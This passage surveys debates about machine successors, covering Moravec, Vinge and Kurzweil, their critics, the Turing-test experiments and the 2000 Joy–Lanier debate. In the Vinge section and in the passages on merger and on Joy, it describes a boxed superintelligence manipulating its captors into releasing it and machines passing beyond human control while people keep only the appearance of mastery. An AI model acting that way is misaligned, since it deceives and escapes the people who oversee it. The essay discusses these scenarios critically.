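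The paradox would lead one to expect this, and Moravec allowed for it. In *After Life* he predicted that by 2030 robot makers would be able to buy "superb intellectual capabilities" from the AI industry. He wrongly expected these to come from programs that reasoned by explicit logic, and wrote that artificial neural networks were at their best in learning tasks suited to slugs. The systems that now write essays and solve Olympiad problems are neural networks. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, Moravec (1998) recalled a disagreement in the 1970s with John McCarthy of Stanford, who thought that existing computers lacked only the right programs, while Moravec thought that they lacked power. The improvement in neural networks partly supports Moravec's view. It also required better designs and far more data, but nobody could have run today's networks on the machines of 1978.

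Moravec also said he would be proved wrong if robots still lacked some animal skill after computers had matched the power of the whole brain, because brains would then have to have something that computers do not. By his own figures computers have now matched it, and robots still find housework hard. But there are more ordinary explanations to rule out first. Machines can learn from the enormous amount of reasoning that people have written down, but almost nobody has recorded what fingers feel while they button a shirt. Robot hands are also poor compared with human ones. Driving once looked just as hard to automate, and machines can now do it. Moravec's date for a robot with human intelligence, 2040, is still fourteen years away, and nothing in robotics so far rules it out.

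### McCarthy's report

McCarthy was one of the first people to read *Mind Children*, because Harvard University Press asked him whether to publish it. In his report, *Review of Moravec's Mind Children* (1986), he recommended publication. He found only some of the ideas convincing, but expected the book to stretch many people's imaginations. He complained that Moravec did not sufficiently acknowledge the wishful thinking in his plans for tiny computers, and suggested that he expand the chapter on personal identity. Most of his other comments were about missing references, a dull history of computing and mistakes in the mathematics.

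He called the projections of computer power "rather dull, though not inaccurate". The claim that machines would soon match the brain's hardware shocked reviewers outside the field, but it was familiar to him as one of the field's founders. He raised no moral objection to a book that looked forward to the end of the human race, although a publisher's reader has no particular duty to do so.

### Penrose on minds and computation

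The mathematician Roger Penrose was much less comfortable. In *Matter Over Mind*, his review for The New York Review of Books, Penrose (1990) accepted that Moravec's case was not absurd if thinking is only computation. But he complained that Moravec treated that premise as settled, and he described two alternatives.

The philosopher John Searle holds that a computer could imitate everything a brain does without being aware of anything. In his best-known argument, he imagines a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding a word. If Searle is right, Penrose wrote, Moravec's robots might well take over, and the planet would then belong to "insentient robots". Penrose himself went further than Searle. He believed that conscious thought involves some physical process no computer can imitate, so computers would never achieve genuine understanding or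 intelligence. His argument rests on Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent set of rules for proving things in arithmetic leaves some truths unproved. Penrose thought mathematicians can see those truths and so cannot be following such rules.

Moravec (1999) answered Searle in *Letter re. "Hello, HAL", NYT Book Review, 3 Jan 1999*, estimating that the man in Searle's Chinese room would need about 50,000 years to produce one second of intelligent conversation. Our sense that nothing in the room understands Chinese comes from picturing a man with a few cards, and it may be worthless for a process on that scale. This weakens Searle's argument but gives no positive reason to think the process does understand.

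Moravec could answer Penrose that mathematicians make mistakes, and that Gödel's theorem applies only if the rules in their heads are consistent, which nobody knows. In the *Scientific American* article, he argued that there was no good evidence that physical law is uncomputable. Machines that solve Olympiad problems also make it harder to claim that computers cannot be intelligent, unless "intelligence" means something that no performance could reveal.

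Penrose's strongest objection to the surgery is that the patient's awareness could gradually fade out. She might not notice the loss of a small piece of her brain, and as less of her conscious self remained, she would be less able to notice anything. The button would not protect her, because a perfect program sends the rest of the brain the same signals as the tissue did. She would therefore say that she feels no difference, whether or not there is one.

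The philosopher David Chalmers later worked out Moravec's best reply in detail. Halfway through the operation, the patient would be talking normally and reasoning well, and would sincerely believe that colours were as bright as ever, although on Penrose's account they would have half faded. It is strange to think that someone whose mind works perfectly could be that wrong about her own experience, but it is possible, and the patient is staking her life on being right. The same doubt applies to the mind children. Moravec told Platt that if a robot seems conscious and says that it is, nobody can prove otherwise. That may be a good reason to treat such a robot politely, but it is a weaker reason to let it inherit the universe.

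### Hayles on the missing body

The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles read the description of the surgery with horror and made it the starting point of *How We Became Posthuman* (1999). She asked how anyone had come to think a mind could move into a completely different material and stay the same. She argued that engineers in the 1940s had defined information without reference to what carries it because this made telephone systems easier to design. Others then forgot that the definition was a convenience and began to treat information as a fluid that can be poured from one container into another, and Moravec treated people the same way. Hayles replied that information always exists in some physical form, and that human thought depends on having a human body.

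Moravec had an answer to the simplest version of this objection, since he gave his patient a new body as soon as she left the old one. If hormones or a heartbeat affect how people think, a program could imitate those too. Pattern identity holds that the body matters only for what it does.

But Moravec's own work supports Hayles more than this reply suggests. Moravec's paradox implies that most of human intelligence lies in seeing and moving, abilities suited to a particular kind of body. He also conceded that competition would eliminate the body over time. In his 1993 essay *Pigs in Cyberspace*, he imagined uploaded people who live in simulated bodies, find them wasteful, and gradually replace human ways of thinking with more efficient ones. He wrote that a mind with no trace of its body left "could in no sense be considered any longer human". Filiss, in *Uploading*, quotes this line against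 him and adds that it refutes pattern identity, though the pattern might survive the first transfer and change only later. Hayles and Moravec therefore agreed that uploading would eventually lead to minds that were no longer human, but disagreed about whether to pursue it.

### Weizenbaum on bowing out

Joseph Weizenbaum, who had argued that people should never give some decisions to computers, said that *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. Platt reports the remark but not the reasoning behind it. It is unfair as a comparison of the two authors, because Moravec hated nobody, wanted to give every human being a pension, and hoped that anyone who wished to could join the machines.

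When Platt pressed him about people who did not want this future, Moravec gave two answers. He said that people like himself had as much influence on progress as mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder. He also said that the market would leave everyone free to choose whether to buy a cleaning robot, and then whether to buy a cleverer one. These answers are hard to reconcile, because people have little choice about progress they can't influence. The market also lets them choose only whether to buy the next robot, not what all those purchases lead to. In Čapek's *R.U.R.*, the company made as many robots as the world wanted to buy, and this led to the end of the human race, which no customer had chosen.

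Weizenbaum's charge has more force against the line in Moravec's synopsis where he tells humanity to bow out when it "can no longer contribute". Moravec meant this generously, as a parent might. But it makes people's right to exist depend on their usefulness, a principle most societies reject for the old, the sick and the very young. Moravec rejected it too when he planned pensions for people who would never work. If people who contribute nothing are entitled to a comfortable life in 2050, it is hard to see why their grandchildren should lose that right because the machines have improved.

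## Kurzweil's singularity: humans merging with machines

Moravec expected people to merge with machines only to keep up with them for a while. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil made the merger the central event of this century and predicted dates for it. He calls it the singularity, a term the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had already popularized with a darker forecast.

### Vinge and the end of the human era

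In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He added, "Shortly after, the human era will be ended," but gave no date for this. Because AI enthusiasts had been making such promises for decades, he also gave a range, writing that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

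Vinge saw four ways to reach superhuman intelligence. Computers might achieve it on their own, or large networks might do so together with their users. People might work so closely with computers that the pair counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. He expected any of these to set off the runaway growth in intelligence that I. J. Good had described. But he thought Good had avoided its most disturbing consequence, which was that a superintelligent machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits.

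Vinge did not think anyone could prevent this, since a country that banned the research would only ensure that someone else finished first. He was equally doubtful about locking the machine up. He compared it to a prisoner whose captors think a million times more slowly than he does. Five years of the prisoner's planning would take less than three minutes of the captors' time, and sooner or later he would offer them some "helpful advice" that happened to set him free. Vinge assumed, without arguing for it, that the machine would want to get out.

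Vinge thought amplifying human intelligence was more promising than building an artificial mind, and probably much easier, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems. He suggested letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments, five years before Kasparov tried something similar. But he wrote that he had hoped to find "clearly safer approaches" and had failed. He warned that amplifying individuals could produce a sinister elite. He also thought a mind built from scratch might turn out kinder than an improved human one, because millions of years of deadly competition had shaped human instincts.

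The best he could ask for was that humans would become "their own successors" and be kind to those who stayed behind. Kurzweil thinks this is roughly what will happen.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil led the development of the first program that could read print in any ordinary typeface. He presented his theory in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and expanded it in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) argued that evolution speeds up because each stage supplies better tools for the next. The first cells took billions of years to develop, while *Homo sapiens* took only hundreds of thousands. Early technologies such as fire and the wheel took tens of thousands of years, but by 2001 a major change took only a few years. Like Butler and Moravec, Kurzweil regards technology as a continuation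 of biological evolution. *Kurzweil's Law* (Kurzweil, 2004) called this "indirection": evolution made humans, who made technology and now use it to make the next technology.

Kurzweil's best evidence comes from computing. He plotted how much speed $1,000 would buy with each of 49 calculating machines, beginning with the equipment used in the 1890 American census. The points curved upwards on his logarithmic graph, where a constant doubling time would have produced a straight line. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and every year by the time he was writing.

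Kurzweil explained the curve with a simple model:

1. Computer power is proportional to people's knowledge of how to build computers.
2. That knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the computing done, because engineers use computers to design computers.
3. The amount of money that people spend on computing also grows exponentially.

The first two assumptions give exponential growth, in which every doubling takes equally long. The third makes each doubling take less time than the last. The acceleration in Kurzweil's model therefore depends on people spending ever more on computers, and spending can't outgrow the economy for ever unless the economy speeds up too.

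Kurzweil also claimed, much more broadly, that the overall rate of progress doubles about every decade, so the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the year 2000's rate. If progress in the first decade runs at twice that rate, those ten years bring 20 years of progress. The second decade brings 40, the third brings 80, and the tenth, at 1,024 times the original rate, brings 10,240. The total for the century is 20,460 years.

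That calculation applies the rate each decade reaches at its end to the whole decade. If the rate rises smoothly instead, the total is about 14,800, and if each decade keeps its starting rate, the total is 10,230. Kurzweil wrote "on the order of", which covers all three totals. In *Reinventing humanity*, he described the first steps as 20 years' worth of progress by 2014, then as much again in only seven years.

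The unit in Kurzweil's sum is a bigger problem than the arithmetic, because nobody knows how to measure a year of progress the way they can measure calculations per second per dollar. Someone who thinks electricity and clean water changed life more than smartphones did could conclude that progress has slowed since 1950, and the sum would not show that they were wrong.

### Milestones and S-curves

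Kurzweil plots milestones such as the first cells, the first tools and the printing press, and measures the gaps between them to show that progress in general is accelerating. His Scientific American article *Merging of Mind and Machine* describes the time between "salient events" as growing shorter. But this pattern depends on which events someone chooses as salient, and people remember the recent past in more detail than the distant past. A historian in 1900 would have listed the telegraph, the telephone and the electric light close together at the end, and could have concluded that a singularity was due in about 1910.

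In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil replied by combining fifteen lists that other people had compiled, including ones from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan. This answers the charge that he picked the events to suit himself, but not the point about memory, because all the compilers were looking back from roughly the same date. The physicist Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil had used, argued from the same data that the milestones fit an S-curve, on which change speeds up, peaks and then slows down.

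Kurzweil acknowledges that exponential growth often hits a limit, and gives the example of rabbits in Australia, which multiply until they run out of food and space. He accepts that every particular technology follows an S-curve, and in 2001 he expected the shrinking of transistors to reach its limit by 2019. But he argues that a new technology takes over each time an old one flattens out. Computing had already passed from electromechanical machines to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He thought that the physical limits of matter and energy would not be a constraint for a couple of centuries.

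Four successful handovers are encouraging, but they don't guarantee a fifth. Kurzweil expected the next one to be to three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes. Instead, computing has kept getting cheaper mostly through flat silicon chips that do many simple operations at once. The cost has also fallen more slowly than he predicted. He estimated that the brain does 20 quadrillion calculations a second, 200 times Moravec's later figure, and that $1,000 would buy that much by about 2023. The graphics card that met Moravec's target in 2025 cost about $2,000, so per dollar it fell short of Kurzweil's target by a factor of about 400. If we count the cruder arithmetic that neural networks use, which is closer to what he had in mind, the gap shrinks to a factor of perhaps ten or twenty. That would be a delay of only a few years, but his curve required the doubling time to keep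 shrinking after 2000, and it seems to have lengthened.

### From 2029 to 2045

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes Kurzweil's repeated prediction that AI will match people at every human ability by 2029, and his prediction that by 2045 people will "multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging with the machines. He calls this the singularity. His 2024 book kept both dates, though by then he was predicting a millionfold increase. He expects growth to remain finite in 2045, but people who have not merged with the machines will no longer be able to follow it.

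In Kurzweil's account, the merger begins with studying the brain. Researchers can already slice a frozen brain and map it layer by layer, but he expected a better method by about 2030, in which billions of robots the size of blood cells would travel through the capillaries and record each connection from close by. Engineers would use the scans to build better AI. Similar robots would then link living brains to computers so that people could think with both. *The Singularity Is Nearer* puts this step in the 2030s. Eventually he expected people to move their minds to faster hardware altogether, because a connection between neurons performs only about 200 calculations a second, and electronic circuits were already about ten million times faster.

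No such robots exist. The brain implants that let paralysed patients move a cursor require surgery and record from a few thousand points at most, in an organ with more than 80 billion neurons. Kurzweil's argument depends on the order in which human-level AI and brain connections arrive. If machines can do everything people can by 2029 but people cannot connect to them until 2060, people would spend about thirty years alongside machines that were improving without them.

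Kurzweil counts the result of the merger as human because the machine part would derive from human brains and continue human culture. He wrote that "our civilization will remain human", and in many ways more human than it is now, though the word would no longer have a strictly biological meaning. He also regards going beyond one's limits as the essence of being human, so merging with machines would itself be a human thing to do.

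Kurzweil was less confident than Moravec that the individual would survive. Moravec believed that a person is a pattern, which any copy preserves. Kurzweil saw the appeal of this view, since the atoms in a body are always changing. But he imagined someone scanning him in his sleep, building a new Ray, and then telling him that nobody needed the old one any more. He would conclude that the new Ray was someone else. Replacing his brain a little at a time seemed different, but it would also leave a new Ray in place of the old one, and he could not say why it should turn out better. His essay leaves the puzzle open, even though he recommends the operation.

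### How good his forecasts have been

*The Age of Spiritual Machines* contained predictions for 2009, 2019 and 2029, so people can check them, but different reviewers reach quite different conclusions about their accuracy.

| Forecasts for | Graded by | Statements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Kurzweil | 108 | 89 entirely correct, 13 essentially correct |
| 2009 | 9 volunteers | 172 | about half right |
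| 2019 | 34 volunteers | 105 | 24% true or weakly true, 67% false or weakly false |

The figures in the first row come from IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, which calls scoring his predictions "a difficult and contentious exercise". Kurzweil's business partner Peter Diamandis repeats a count that covers 147 predictions made since the 1990s and puts their accuracy at 86 percent. Luu discusses the same count in *Futurist predictions*.

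The researcher Stuart Armstrong organised both outside gradings of Kurzweil's predictions. For the first, described in *Assessing Kurzweil*, he split the predictions for 2009 into separate statements, which volunteers marked on a five-point scale from true to false, each in a different random order. In *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019*, Armstrong thought that getting about half of the 2009 predictions right was pretty good for forecasts ten years ahead. The 2019 predictions did much worse. According to Slashdot, the volunteers marked 52 percent of the statements as plainly false and only 12 percent as plainly true. Kurzweil had expected phone calls in 2019 to routinely include three-dimensional images projected into the eye.

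Vague wording explains some of the difference between Kurzweil's scores and the volunteers'. One commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* pointed out that charitable graders will count a vague prediction as true and others won't. The volunteers came partly from a forum for people enthusiastic about the future, so they were probably not hostile. Another commenter thought Kurzweil had done much better on software than on hardware and biology. Speech recognition and machine translation did become as useful as he predicted, but some years late.

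Kurzweil's record is worst on hardware and biology, which counts against the merger view in particular because it depends on robots in the bloodstream. His prediction of human-level AI is mostly about software.

### The bet on 2029

In 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. In this test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a computer and a person and tries to tell which is which. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) puts the stake at $20,000.

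*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets demanding rules. Three judges each interview one computer and three people for two hours apiece, 24 hours in total. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the people. In *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002), Kapor noted that the computer would have to communicate by text at least as competently as a person. He doubted that it could, because much of what people know comes from having a body and feelings.

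Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, gave judges five minutes to talk to a person and a machine at the same time. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was instructed to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture, judges picked it as the human over the real person 73 percent of the time. Without that persona, they picked it 36 percent of the time. ELIZA, Weizenbaum's program from the 1960s, scored 23 percent, slightly more than GPT-4o without a persona.

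Longer conversations have given mixed results. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) set no time limit, and only one judge in 37 games mistook the machine for the person. It also reports that Jones and Bergen repeated their experiment with fifteen-minute games, in which GPT-5 passed as human 59 percent of the time. But the untimed games used GPT-4-Turbo, an older model without the same persona, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference was due to time.

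A Finnish experiment suggests that better models can pass as human for longer than a quick chat. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail in Finnish, which supplies far less training text than English. Instead of writing a persona for the model, they had it write its own instructions. In 36 games lasting 30 to 100 minutes, the judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and too unsure for their answer to count 3 times. Judges who went by style did worse than chance, mainly because they assumed that anyone writing colloquial Finnish must be human. The 14 attempts to catch the machine out on bodily experience, as Kapor might have advised, did no better than guessing. But judges asked only about five questions each on average, far fewer than two hours of conversation would allow. In an earlier test among rock climbers, which Segersven and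 Henttonen cite, a model could use the slang but could not talk convincingly about fear.

None of these experiments followed the rules of the bet. They make it likely that Kurzweil will win, perhaps early, but a win would prove less than he supposed in 2002, when he treated passing as a sign of human-level intelligence. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen now thinks that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". GPT-4.5 won partly by making the sort of mistakes people make. Kurzweil's broader forecast for 2029, that AI will do everything any human can, also includes physical tasks such as folding laundry.

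### Has the singularity arrived?

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem from 1859 that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. Two days later Musk declared that undeniable superintelligence had arrived and welcomed everyone to the singularity. According to El Cronista (2026), he did not say which model he meant or offer specific evidence.

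Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, answered that no car could yet drive itself everywhere and in all conditions, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. He called this "a rather strange kind of superintelligence", NDTV reported in *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). LeCun had already used the 20-hour figure against Musk in March 2024, after Kurzweil had repeated his date of 2029, according to Bảo Lâm's *Musk bị phản bác khi nói 'AI sắp thông minh hơn'*.

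One reader replied that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training. That is a fair explanation of the difference, but the difference remains, because Musk's cars have had billions of hours of data. LeCun is right that even a great mathematical proof doesn't establish superiority in nearly every field, which Bostrom's definition requires. However, his examples are weaker evidence against the singularity than against superintelligence, because a machine that couldn't drive might still start Good's runaway if it could design better machines.

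Whether Musk was right also depends on which singularity he meant. Vinge's begins when superhuman minds drive progress faster than people can follow. Bostrom, quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* in August, saw the "first stirrings" of machines improving themselves. But he compared using current AI to working with a brilliant recruit who is always on the first day of the job, because the systems do not keep learning. By Kurzweil's definition, Musk's claim is false. Marcus had made this point about earlier announcements by Musk and Altman in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, arguing that people were supposed to merge with AI through links to their brains and clearly have not. The merger was meant to prevent superintelligence from arriving while people were still separate from it.

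### Merger as displacement by stages

Kurzweil's plan would keep humans central only if the merged minds were still human in a sense that mattered to the people who became them. Suppose a woman adds a machine part with one percent of her brain's power, and its power doubles every year. After about seven years it matches her brain, and ten years after that her brain does about a thousandth of the thinking. Something similar happened in chess, where Vinge had hoped for teams of humans and computers, but the person was no longer needed once the engines were good enough.

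Kurzweil would answer that she was never just her brain. In his view, the machine part is as much hers as the rest, and she has grown as a child does. That is reasonable if the new part takes on her memories and cares about what she cares about, but the doubling guarantees only that it gets more powerful. Vinge worried about this even in his best case. A mind that lives indefinitely has to keep growing, and he asked what "fellow-feeling" it could have with the soul it had originally been once it was great enough. Adults may not feel much for the toddlers they once were either, but they didn't grow up by choosing upgrades that a company designed and can change.

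Kurzweil's reason for calling the outcome human is also too broad. If machine intelligence counts as human because people's brains supplied the design, then so do Moravec's robots and any AI trained on human writing, and humanity would survive by definition even if every person died. The merger differs from displacement only if actual people survive it, and Kurzweil admitted that he could not settle whether they would.

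People who refuse to merge would keep their humanity in the ordinary sense but lose control. Kurzweil predicted that technology would "literally get out of our control" and that people would be wrong to think they could pull the plug. To unenhanced people, he wrote, the new minds would "appear to be their transcendent servants", using a trivial part of their intelligence to meet human needs. Vinge had similarly imagined giving those who stayed behind the "appearance" of being masters of godlike slaves. The human-centred view requires that people be able to overrule the machines, but neither author expected unenhanced people to have that power. They would have to rely on the kindness of minds that had once been human. Vinge was not sure this was better than relying on a machine, given how evolution had shaped people.

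## The debate of 2000: Joy, Lanier and the charge of religion

Most early critics of Moravec and Kurzweil were scholars who doubted that a machine could have a mind. In 2000 two technologists criticised Moravec and Kurzweil on other grounds. Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, feared that their predictions would come true and wanted people to give up some kinds of research. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, thought that the predictions depended on a dogma and on software that nobody knew how to write. He compared the dogma to a religion, and the scholar Robert Geraci later developed a similar comparison in detail.

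### Joy's warning

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for *Wired*, Joy (2000) traced his alarm to a conversation in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998. He was sitting with the philosopher John Searle when Kurzweil joined them, and Kurzweil and Searle resumed an argument from a conference panel. Kurzweil said people were going to become robots or fuse with them. Searle said this couldn't happen, because robots couldn't be conscious. Joy had thought of such robots as science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil, who gave him part of the manuscript of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*.

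One passage in Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* troubled Joy most. In it, people let machines make more and more decisions because the machines decide better. Eventually the decisions become too complex for people, and switching the machines off would amount to suicide. If people do keep control, it belongs to a tiny elite that no longer needs anyone else's work. Joy turned the page and found that the author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter. Joy thought Kaczynski's actions were criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning. Searle's objection that machines cannot be conscious does not answer that reasoning, since neither outcome requires a machine that feels anything. Samuel Butler had described machines taking over in much the same way in 1863.

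Joy's own argument was about genetic engineering, robotics, and nanotechnology, which means building things molecule by molecule. He thought that an engineered germ or a tiny robot, unlike a nuclear bomb, might copy itself. A single one that doubled every hour would become more than 16 million in a day. Nuclear weapons also required rare materials and large, secret facilities, but Joy expected the new weapons to require little except knowledge, so a small group or even one person could make them. In the worst accident he described, known as "gray goo", microscopic machines multiply until they have destroyed all life.

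The two differences do not apply equally to all three technologies. Germs already copy themselves, and one skilled person might alter them. A robot that copied itself would need mines, chip factories and power stations, which is why Butler's fictional author compared a machine to a city. Joy worried least about software because he thought runaway copying could at worst bring down a network. That was reasonable when computers controlled much less, but an AI program is also software, and anyone with enough hardware can copy and run it.

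Joy considered building defences but rejected the idea. Eric Drexler, who had popularised nanotechnology, had proposed a protective shield of tiny machines. Joy thought it might attack living things, as an immune system sometimes attacks its own body. He saw only one realistic choice, "relinquishment", which meant limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He pointed out that the United States had unilaterally given up biological weapons because it realised that they are hard to invent but easy to copy. A treaty followed in 1972. He admitted that checking compliance would be harder this time, since companies rather than armies were doing most of the work. Inspectors would need access to commercial secrets, and scientists would need an ethical code and the courage to report violations.

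The treaty is a weaker precedent than Joy suggested. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built an enormous germ-weapons programme, the kind of cheating his critics expected. Still, most countries have no such weapons, and a rule that some countries break may reduce a danger without removing it.

### Kurzweil, Brown and Duguid

Kurzweil took the danger seriously. In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos* (2001), he even criticised another opponent of relinquishment for doubting that machines could replicate themselves. But he wrote that giving up technological progress would be "economic suicide", and in *Promise and Peril* (2000) he called for ethical guidelines and oversight of developments he considered inevitable.

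He did accept relinquishment "at the right level", a phrase quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Fine grained relinquishment of nanotechnology*. His example was a guideline from the institute, which Drexler had founded, that engineers should not build machines that could copy themselves in the natural environment. Another safeguard, the "broadcast architecture", would keep the copying instructions out of the machines and send them from a central computer, so that stopping the signal would stop the copying.

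This concession narrows the dispute a good deal. If engineers can agree not to build one dangerous kind of machine, then not every development is inevitable, and the remaining questions are how much to give up and who will check. Kurzweil and Joy agreed on one case in October 2005, when they wrote jointly in *The New York Times* that publishing the full genome of the 1918 influenza virus had been extremely foolish.

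John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, thought that Joy had left society out. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, Brown and Duguid (2000) complained that futurists count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as though the first step made all the others easy. Their main example was nuclear power. In *Don't Count Society Out*, Brown and Duguid (2001) recalled that experts in 1974 were still predicting 4,000 American nuclear plants by the end of the century. The country had about 100 by then, because protesters, regulators, accidents and costs had limited construction. They also argued that replication depends on surroundings. A virus that kills its hosts too efficiently destroys its own means of spreading, and they expected the first self-copying machines to be feeble and to work only in controlled conditions.

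They had an ingenious explanation for why some warnings do not come true. Thomas Malthus predicted that population would outrun food, and H. G. Wells that technology would crush society. In their view, both men helped prevent these outcomes by raising the alarm. Joy's essay would then be one of the brakes he could not find. But a warning can prevent harm this way only if people act on it, so the explanation gives no reason to ignore one.

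Brown and Duguid did worse when they described machines. They wrote that robots could not learn in any significant way and that computer science was about as far as ever from matching the language of a five-year-old. At a conference in 2000, robotics experts had been asked to rate the possibility that robots would eventually displace people on a scale from zero to five, and they collectively answered zero. Raj Reddy, who founded Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, doubted that society would invest billions of dollars in robots that exceeded human abilities, according to Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia*. Chatbots now write better than most adults, and companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI. Brown and Duguid knew that society can speed up a technology as well as restrain it, but nearly all their examples were of restraint. Hundreds of millions of people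 use chatbots, whereas few wanted a nuclear plant next door.

### The Stanford symposium

On 1 April 2000, Joy faced Kurzweil and Moravec at Stanford University. Douglas Hofstadter, the author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, had organised a public symposium on the question "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" The other speakers were:

- John Holland, who invented genetic algorithms, a way of improving programs by something like breeding
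- John Koza, who used similar methods to evolve whole programs
- Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnology researcher
- Kevin Kelly of *Wired*
- Frank Drake, an astronomer who searched for signals from other civilisations

*Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* (Ceptual Institute, 2000) estimates that 700 to 800 people attended. In *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special*, Engelbart (2000) forwarded the announcement to colleagues and asked whether people would become "collectively capable enough, soon enough".

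An audience member noted on the blog Gondwanaland (2000) that Hofstadter had not invited anyone who believed that intelligence requires a biological brain, so nobody spoke for Searle or Penrose. The speakers disagreed about how soon intelligent machines would come and whether to give up dangerous research.

Kurzweil and Moravec expected the machines within decades. Holland thought they would come eventually, but not by 2100. Slashdot's *Summary Of Symposium On Spiritual Machines* gives his reason as "progress in software has not followed Moore's law". His example was the board game Go, in which each added row multiplies the number of possible positions and so can cancel years of improvement in computer speed. He added that predictions thirty years ahead always fail unless a strong theory supports them. Kurzweil claimed that something like Moore's law applied to software too, but mentioned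 only better tools for programmers when Holland pressed him.

Holland was right that speed alone would not be enough to master Go. The program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 had learned which moves deserved attention instead of trying them all. But engineers built it, and the language models that followed, without a strong theory of intelligence, using methods that worked before anyone could fully explain why.

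In the argument over relinquishment, Koza gave Joy some support, while Merkle and Moravec opposed him. Merkle first wanted more research into whether nanotechnology would favour attackers or defenders. When Joy asked him the same question about biological weapons, he said he wasn't sure. In organism.earth's transcript of *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100*, Moravec compared the new technologies to dynamite. He argued that anyone can learn to make explosives, yet societies have developed ways to limit the harm. He expected an engineered disease to do considerable damage, but thought a thousand times as many people would then work on a cure as had made the disease. He put the chance of stopping these technologies at "essentially zero".

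Moravec's argument depends on enough people surviving the first attack to learn from it. According to the notes in Ceptual Institute's *Robo-Souls* (2000), Holland said the important thing was to avoid unrecoverable mistakes. The world can probably recover from most diseases, but if machines came to outthink everyone trying to control them, a thousand times as many defenders might not help.

Kelly thought robots would not replace humanity. In The Technium's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, he argued that replacement is rare in nature because a new species usually finds a new way to live instead of taking over an old one. Machines would similarly become many different kinds of mind. A calculator already beats everyone at arithmetic without threatening anyone. The argument is plausible for calculators, but less plausible for machines whose advantage over people would be like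 people's advantage over gorillas.

Late in the afternoon, Kurzweil read out a mock press release in which Joy gave up all work on computers, and the audience laughed. Within half an hour, Kurzweil conceded that developing everything without limit was probably naive. The report of these events openly favours Joy, but the concession fits what Kurzweil wrote later that year.

### Lanier's half a manifesto

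In September 2000, Lanier, in *One Half a Manifesto*, attacked what he called "cybernetic totalism". He listed six beliefs:

1. Patterns of information are the best way to understand reality.
2. People are nothing more than such patterns.
3. Subjective experience does not exist, or is too marginal to matter.
4. Darwin's theory, or something like it, is also the best account of all culture and creativity.
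5. Faster hardware will inevitably make computer systems better in kind, not just quicker.
6. Computer science will absorb biology and physics, and soon there will be a turning point after which human life is impossible or unrecognisable.

Lanier called the sixth belief an eschatology, a doctrine about the end of the world, and thought that people had to accept the other five first. He considered information a good metaphor for minds and cells but objected to treating it as the only one. In a passage quoted in Emergent Epistemology Salon's *Cybernetic Totalism* (2008), he compared the difference to that between "humble science and dogmatic religion". Kurzweil accepted part of this argument in his reply, Edge's *One Half an Argument*, agreeing that subjective experience is real and important.

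Lanier's practical objection was to the fifth belief. Chips had improved enormously, but programs had not improved in the same way. Real computers break for reasons people can't always work out, and new software has to fit around old software that nobody dares to replace. He expected bad software to keep near-immortality too expensive for all but a few people. He reasoned that if it ever became cheap, the biological weapons Joy feared would become cheap too.

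Like Lanier, Joy had spent his career struggling with unreliable software. Lanier concluded that programmers would not be able to build the promised machines, while Joy concluded that they might build them badly. Both could be right at different times, since software can be too poor to think in 2000 and powerful but still unreliable in 2026.

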